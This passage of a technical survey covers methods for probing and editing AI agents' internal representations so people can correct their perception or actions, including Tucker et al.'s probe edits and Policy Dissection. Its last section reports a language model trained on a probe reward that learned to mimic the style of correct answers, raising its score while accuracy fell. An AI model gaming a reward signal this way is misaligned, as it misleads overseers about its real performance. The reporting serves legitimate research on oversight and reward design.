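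where π* is the best policy with noise added. The sum covers every state the actor might be assuming, and the product combines the evidence from all the actions. Blind spots and noise leave different patterns. An agent that can't distinguish red objects from green ones makes the same kind of mistake whenever the object is red, while random errors occur with both colours.

In the first test, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but could not observe colour. It also acted at random 10 percent of the time. After 100 actions, the method assigned a 70 percent probability to colour being the only blind spot, which was correct. It overestimated the rate of random actions, with 40 percent as its most likely value. Including random actions in the model still helped, because without them the method attributed random mistakes to blind spots the agent did not have.

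In the second test, people prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of their actions were errors, but only 7 percent involved those two ingredients. The method identified the exact pair of blind spots about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent by chance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method assumes that, apart from noise, the actor does its best with what it perceives. Without that assumption, behaviour alone could not locate the fault. A robot whose camera records no colour, one whose network discards colour, and one whose policy ignores it would all collect red objects as readily as green ones. The method would identify a colour blind spot in all three, while probes on the observation and the network's layers could distinguish them.

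## Repairing an agent's perception by editing its representations

A researcher who knows which fact an agent has wrong can try to correct it without retraining the agent. Tucker and colleagues tried this in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, using the gradient edit from their work on parse trees. They made simulated agents fail to perceive a car, an obstacle or their own position, then edited the agents' representations until a probe's output was correct.

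### The human-assisted decision problem

They start with a team of agents that share a reward *R*. If *S* is the true state of the world, and agent *i* has observation *o*ᵢ and policy πᵢ, training looks for the policies that maximize

*R*(*S*, π₁(*o*₁), π₂(*o*₂), …)

At test time, a person joins the team with an observation *o*ₕ of her own, which may include things an agent has missed. The problem is to find a hybrid policy *h* that combines her observation with the agent's observation and policy to choose the agent's action:

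*a*ᵢ = *h*(*o*ₕ, *o*ᵢ, πᵢ)

A hybrid policy is good if the team earns a high reward when agent *i* uses it. But the agent never trained with people, so its network has no input for what the person knows. For example, a network that drives from camera images can't take a spoken warning about a car on the left as input.

This definition allows many solutions, including one where the person takes control. Tucker and colleagues propose inserting the fact she knows into the agent's representation and letting the agent choose its actions. This can work only if the network already represents facts of that kind.

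### Train, freeze, edit

Their method has three steps:

1. Train the agent on its task, then freeze its weights.
2. Train a probe to predict some property, such as whether a car is nearby, from the agent's representations at one layer.
3. At test time, edit that layer's representation until the probe reports the supplied value, then run the remaining layers to get an action.

The paper prints the update in the third step as

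*z*′ = *z*′ + δ∇*L*(*p*(*z*′), *s*′)

where *s*′ is the supplied value. With this plus sign, each update would raise the probe's loss *L* and move its output away from *s*′. The text describes editing until the loss falls below 0.001 or a fixed number of updates runs out, so the sign should be a minus, as in the procedure for parse trees.

The researchers ran each experiment with five newly trained networks or teams. As with BERT, they tried probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9.

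### An image classifier

The first experiment used an image classifier instead of an agent. The researchers trained a small network to sort CIFAR10 photographs into ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck, with about 51 percent accuracy. They trained probes on its third layer to predict whether a photograph showed an animal or a vehicle. For each of 1,000 test images, they then edited that layer's representation towards the correct category.

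Accuracy rose to 53 percent with an ordinary linear probe and to 54 percent with dropout added. Edits of 600 updates did better than edits of 200 or 400. A two-layer probe did much better than a linear one, but a third layer did not help further. The linear probe without dropout stands in for an older method called TCAV, which moves a representation along a straight direction for a concept, such as stripes, and measures the effect on an output, such as "zebra".

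This is the only one of their experiments in which the network made the mistakes by itself, and the gain was small. The supplied fact couldn't help much with many of the errors, since knowing that a photograph shows an animal does not help distinguish a cat from a dog. A simpler way to use the same fact is to ignore the vehicle classes when the image shows an animal and pick the most probable of the rest. That would eliminate every confusion between animals and vehicles. Tucker and colleagues did not compare their edit with this method, so it is hard to say whether 54 percent is a good result.

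### One episode at a traffic junction

The second experiment used the traffic simulation, where cars observe only the cells around them. After 3,000 training episodes with up to five cars, fewer than 1 percent of runs ended in a collision. The next test used pairs of cars and hid all nearby cars from one of them. In this test, 14 percent of runs ended in a collision.

The researchers used three-layer probes to predict, from the second layer of a car's network, whether another car was next to the intersection. At every time step, they updated the affected car's representation 50 times so that the probe's output matched the true state of the road.

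In this hypothetical episode, car A can't detect other cars, car B is approaching on the other road, and the cars have learned in training to let B's road go first. The probabilities are invented.

| Time step | Position of B | Probe on A, before the edit | Probe on A, after the edit | A without the edit | A with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Still far away | 2% | 2% | Goes up to the intersection | Goes up to the intersection |
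| 2 | Next to the intersection | 2% | 99% | Enters and collides with B | Stops |
| 3 | Past the intersection | 2% | 2% | – | Enters safely |

At step 2, A's observation is the same as on an empty road, so its first two layers compute the representation for an empty road. The edit replaces this with one that the probe associates with a nearby car, and the rest of the network then makes A stop. These cars have no memory, so if B were still waiting at step 3, A would need the edit again.

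The edit only makes A perceive the car, and A still decides how to respond. If A's road had priority, A should still go after the edit, because B would stop. Ordering A to stop in that case could leave both cars waiting.

With the edits, the median success rate across the five teams was above 99 percent for every dropout rate up to 0.8, which matches the cars' performance with a normal view. At a dropout rate of 0.9, it was 94 percent, perhaps because probes trained with that much dropout had too little input to learn the property well. Dropout did not improve the success rate here, but the rate was already above 99 percent without it and could hardly have risen.

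The result shows that the policy responds to the edited activations. But the researchers measured success only by collisions, so a car that stopped too often would also have scored well. They also did not test random edits of the same size, some of which might have made the car more cautious.

### A lost child and a blindfolded parent

The third experiment is better evidence that the edits supply specific information. A parent and a child start in different cells of a 5-by-5 grid, where each cell has a 10 percent chance of containing an obstacle. The parent has 20 time steps to reach the child, which can't move. Hitting an obstacle stops the parent for the rest of the episode.

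The parent observes its own location and the cells around it, but not the child. The child observes its own location once, at the start, and can send messages to the parent at every step. The two agents develop their own code for these messages during training. All five teams learned to succeed every time.

The researchers trained probes to predict the child's location from the child's network, and the obstacles around the parent from the parent's network. Both networks are LSTMs. Each edit changed the hidden vector and the memory cell, using a separate probe for each. Every test started with the child in the upper right corner and the parent in the lower left.

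In the lost-child experiment, the researchers told the child it was in the upper left corner, and the parent never found it. When they edited the child's representation towards its true location, the success rate rose to nearly 80 percent. Editing for more time steps always helped, but with a dropout rate of 0.9, the first two steps were enough. For edits lasting only one or two steps, low dropout rates did worse than no dropout, while rates above 0.5 did better. Tucker and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for future work.

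When the researchers hid all obstacles from the parent, roughly half the episodes failed. We would expect about that many failures from a parent that walks straight to the child, because the shortest route between opposite corners passes through seven other cells, and all seven are clear with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Editing the parent's representation towards the true obstacle map reduced the failures. More updates helped, and probes with dropout rates between 0.5 and 0.8 often did better than probes without dropout.

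With both faults present, edits using a dropout rate of 0.7 raised the success rate from 0 to 72 percent. Edits to two agents can therefore work in the same episode.

The lost child is the most convincing case. A random disturbance might make a car stop, but it would rarely lead the parent to the right one of 25 cells. The child's network also had to send its corrected location in a code that nobody had deciphered, and the parent interpreted the message correctly.

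The researchers tested the parent for redundancy as they did BERT, by splitting its 128-number hidden vector in half. Each half held an estimated 0.7 nats of information about nearby obstacles, and the whole vector held 0.8, which gives an overlap of

0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats

Most of the information in one half is therefore also in the other. The researchers also found some redundancy in the child's network and in the traffic agents.

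### How far the repairs go

Tucker and colleagues planted the faults in their agents, so they already knew what each agent had missed and when. Their experiments don't test whether anyone could find a fault in time to correct it. The probe alone could not reveal a fault, because a reading of "no car" is an error only if there is a car, and something other than the agent has to detect the car.

In these experiments, the simulator supplied the corrections. The paper presents the edits as help from a person, but it describes no human participants. A real person would sometimes be late or wrong, and an agent that accepts corrections would also accept mistaken ones. The researchers did not test how much damage a wrong fact would do.

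The agents' faults were also all in their observations. Their networks worked normally and had learned to represent cars and obstacles from undamaged observations. An edit could therefore start from one familiar representation, such as that of an empty road, and move towards another. A network that can't recognise cars in fog may have no suitable representation of a car to move towards. The closest test of a fault inside the network is the image classifier, which the edits improved only modestly.

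The experiments also provide little evidence about linear probes. The traffic probes had three layers, though two-layer probes worked about as well, and the paper does not give the depth of the grid-world probes. Only the classifier experiment compared linear probes with deeper ones, and the two-layer probe performed best. Editing through a deeper probe can still repair behaviour, but a successful repair doesn't show that the agent stores the fact linearly.

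### Two simpler repairs

In the traffic and grid-world experiments, Tucker and colleagues removed a car, an obstacle or a location from the observation. The more obvious repair was to put it back, since the simulator still had the true value, and the agents would then have performed as they did in training. The researchers could also have overridden the action and made the car stop. They did not compare their method with either alternative.

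Correcting the observation is probably better when possible, because it needs no probe and gives the network the kind of input it was trained on. But it can be hard when the person's knowledge doesn't have the same form as the observation. Someone who hears a car near the intersection may not know which of the neighbouring cells it is in. If the observation is a camera image, she would have to paint a realistic car into it. The classifier experiment has the same difficulty, since no single pixel represents "animal".

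A person can override an agent's action when the right action is obvious, but in other cases this requires knowing more than correcting the agent's perception does. In the blindfolded-parent experiment, a person could point out an obstacle without knowing where the child was, and the parent would decide whether to go above or below it. To override the parent's move, the person would need to know the destination. The child makes no moves, and the person would have to decipher the code to override its message.

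Editing is therefore most useful when a person knows a fact but can neither express it as an observation nor work out the best action. It requires access to the agent's activations, labelled data to train the probe, and a network that already represents the property. As discussed for syntax, an edit may also create a representation that the network would never produce. Comparing all three repairs on the same faults would show when editing is worth the extra work.

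### Agents built with named concepts

A designer can make a new agent easier to correct by giving its network a layer in which each unit represents a named concept, such as "car on the left", and training those units with labels. A person can then correct the agent by overwriting a unit, without training a separate probe or computing a gradient. If later layers receive only the named units, there is no hidden second copy of the fact to correct.

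Tucker and colleagues mention a related approach, concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced for image recognition in 2020. It trains a network so that people can easily identify which activations correspond to which concepts. Tucker and colleagues wanted a method for existing networks, which can no longer be trained this way.

The main drawback of named concepts is that the designer has to choose and label them in advance. If "patch of ice" is not on the list, nobody can correct the agent's perception of ice. The designer can add unnamed units so that the network keeps other useful information, but those units may also encode the named concepts, in which case overwriting the named unit may not be enough. Researchers do not have to plan ahead with probes, because they can train one for any property the finished network represents.

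### Policy Dissection

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, also changed the activations of finished agents, but to produce movements rather than to supply facts. Their method looks for single units that drive particular aspects of movement, such as speed or turning:

1. Run the agent for several episodes and record the output of every unit along with the agent's movements.
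2. Turn each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly it oscillates at each frequency over time.
3. For each aspect of movement, choose the unit whose spectrogram is most similar.
4. Overwrite that unit's output with a chosen value to produce the movement.

The sign of the value depends on whether the unit and the movement rise and fall together. The researchers use ρ = 1 − 2|*p*|/π, where *p* is the average phase difference between the two, so ρ is 1 when the two are in step and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The researchers multiply ρ by a size they usually find by trial and error.

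The tests used simulated driving agents. Training scenes had about two other cars and no obstacles, while the 20 test scenes had about six cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers could intervene either by controlling the steering and throttle themselves or by pressing a key that activated the chosen units. The table shows averages per episode for agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC.

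| Driver | Steps with human input | Collisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 0 | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO agent, person steers in takeovers | 30.6 | 0.32 | 92% |
| PPO agent, person activates units | 2.6 | 0.05 | 95% |
| SAC agent alone | 0 | 5.75 | 75% |
| SAC agent, person steers in takeovers | 26.5 | 0.42 | 90% |
| SAC agent, person activates units | 2.9 | 0.80 | 95% |
| Person alone | 405.6 | 0.47 | 95% |

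This comparison of an edit with an override is close to the one missing from the work of Tucker and colleagues. Both kinds of takeover helped a lot. Activating units needed far less input than steering, since one key press could start a whole manoeuvre, and it succeeded as often or slightly more often. However, it did not always reduce collisions. With the SAC agent, there were more than when people steered.

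In another test, the researchers put a four-legged robot that could sense only its own body in a simulated forest. By itself, it moved forward about 6.6 metres before getting stuck. When a person activated its units for turning and speed, it averaged 16.9 metres, close to the 18.6 metres of a robot trained there with vision.

Neither test repaired the agent's perception. The person noticed the tree and chose the turn, and the robot had no more information about the tree than before. Policy Dissection is therefore a convenient way to override an agent's actions while the agent's own network handles details such as balance. Li, Peng and colleagues tested it only on continuous movement with numerical observations, not images, and they warn that it does not guarantee safety.

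### Activation edits in newer robot policies

Researchers have since tried activation edits on a wider range of robot policies. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) edits policies that guide several robots through a shared space. It presents this as the first such intervention on learned robot policies, although Li, Peng and colleagues had overwritten units in the policies of simulated robots three years earlier. Its tests show that an edit has to preserve the activations related to the robot's own dynamics, or the robot may attempt movements it can't physically make. Damaging other information in a representation can thus be more serious for a robot than for a language model.

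Two methods edit the representations of larger policies that combine vision and language. *RoboIRS* (2026) compares activations from successful and failed attempts and uses the difference to steer a frozen policy in unfamiliar conditions, in simulation and on real robots. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) multiplies the activations by a gate that it computes from a formula, without gradients or an additional trained model.

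Steering towards success is easier to apply than Tucker and colleagues' method because nobody has to identify the missing fact. But for the same reason, an improvement would not show that the robot now perceives its surroundings correctly, because the edit could instead make its grip firmer or its movements slower.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) examines a more specific property, the robot's goal. It uses a linear probe to read the goal and edits the activations at each position in the sequence of action tokens (the units in which the model outputs movements). The goal is spread over many tokens, so an edit at one position could miss part of it, much as an edit to a redundant representation can miss a copy.

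Even a correct edit to a robot's representation matters only if it changes what happens in the world. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* therefore examines whether an edit changes the robot's movements so that they produce the intended physical change. It also argues that a probe should be able to predict how a quantity will change under a proposed series of actions, not just its present value. For a moving car, the agent often needs to predict this change correctly.

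Other methods change the agent's actions instead of its activations. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses a probe to read the positions of objects from a robot policy and detects failures such as an empty grasp. It then makes the smallest change to the action that will steer the arm away from the failure. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) lets a user guide a robot by adding simple inputs to its action tokens. Neither method depends on the network responding sensibly to an edited representation, but they also don't give the network any new information about the world.

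### When an edit moves only one thing

A repair should change one fact and leave the others alone. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible. Its example is a household robot that must slide a cup left without disturbing a nearby knife. If one number in the robot's representation mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it affects both.

Suppose the cup's position is *c*, the knife's is *k*, and the representation consists of two numbers:

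*z*₁ = (*c* + *k*)/√2  *z*₂ = (*c* − *k*)/√2

A linear probe can recover both positions exactly, but raising *z*₁ by 1 while keeping *z*₂ fixed raises both *c* and *k* by about 0.71, because the representation is a rotation of the true positions. Zheng and colleagues build on a proof that a certain kind of predictive model, trained without labels, learns the true factors of its world up to an unknown rotation, provided the factors are independent and normally distributed.

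The method, DSReg, separates the factors again by finding the rotation that gives the fewest links between the numbers and the parts of the observation they affect. Say the cup's position affects three pixels and the knife's affects three others. If each number encodes one position, there are 3 + 3 = 6 links. If each number mixes the two positions, it affects all six pixels, which makes 12 links. In practice, DSReg minimises the total strength of the links rather than their count, because this is easier to optimise.

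Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest links isolates every factor if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and the factors' effects do not cancel out. The order and signs of the factors remain undetermined. If the cup and the knife both affected the same three pixels, there would be six links with or without mixing, so counting links could not identify the right rotation.

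In tests on rendered images of 3D shapes, DSReg raised the average correlation between each true factor and the number in the representation that best matched it from 0.64 to 0.92. A linear readout of the factors from the whole representation was equally accurate before and after, with an *R*² of 0.861. Accurate decoding of the factors therefore doesn't guarantee that changing one number will change only one factor.

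DSReg also improved results on all six tests in which a program could use only a few of the numbers in the representation, such as planning the movements of a simulated arm. In the editing tests, the researchers changed one or two numbers, found the closest image in a dataset, and checked that only the intended factors had changed. This tests the representation rather than an agent's reaction to the edit. The researchers have not yet tried DSReg on a physical robot.

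The gradient edit can avoid some of this problem because it changes many numbers at once. In the example above, a linear probe for the cup weights *z*₁ and *z*₂ equally, so the edit raises both by the same amount. This moves only the cup because the directions for the cup and the knife are perpendicular.

Now suppose the two directions are not perpendicular: changing the cup's position moves the representation along (1, 0), and changing the knife's position moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The probe that reads the cup's position exactly has weights (1, −0.75). Editing along those weights until the represented cup position changes by 1 adds (0.64, −0.48) to the representation. This also changes the represented knife position by −0.6, even though the probe is perfectly accurate.

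So even if a network stores every factor linearly, editing one factor without changing the others requires its direction to be perpendicular to theirs. Whitening, which rescales a representation so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, would make the directions perpendicular if the factors were independent. Tucker and colleagues did not measure these side effects. Their success rates suggest that any side effects were usually tolerable, but the lost child reported the right location in four runs out of five, so side effects may have contributed to some of the failures.

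### Probes as training rewards

An agent can't learn to exploit a test-time edit, because its weights stay fixed, but it may learn to exploit a probe that supplies its training reward. The interpretability company Goodfire had some success with such rewards in *Features as Rewards*, which used probes for factual errors to help train a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. Hallucinations fell by 58 percent, but only 10 points of that came from changes in what the model itself wrote. The rest came from using the probes to find and correct errors as it answered. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), performance collapsed. The probe was excellent at recognising correct answers to arithmetic puzzles, but when its score was the only reward, the model learned to imitate the style of correct answers. The average score rose from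 0.45 to 0.99 while true accuracy fell from 57 to 32 percent. One difference is that Goodfire ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly updated the copy from the model in training, so changes in the model's representations could affect the reward. Freezing the copy might not have prevented the collapse, though, because a change in writing style can wrongly raise a probe's score on a frozen model too. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer did prevent the collapse.
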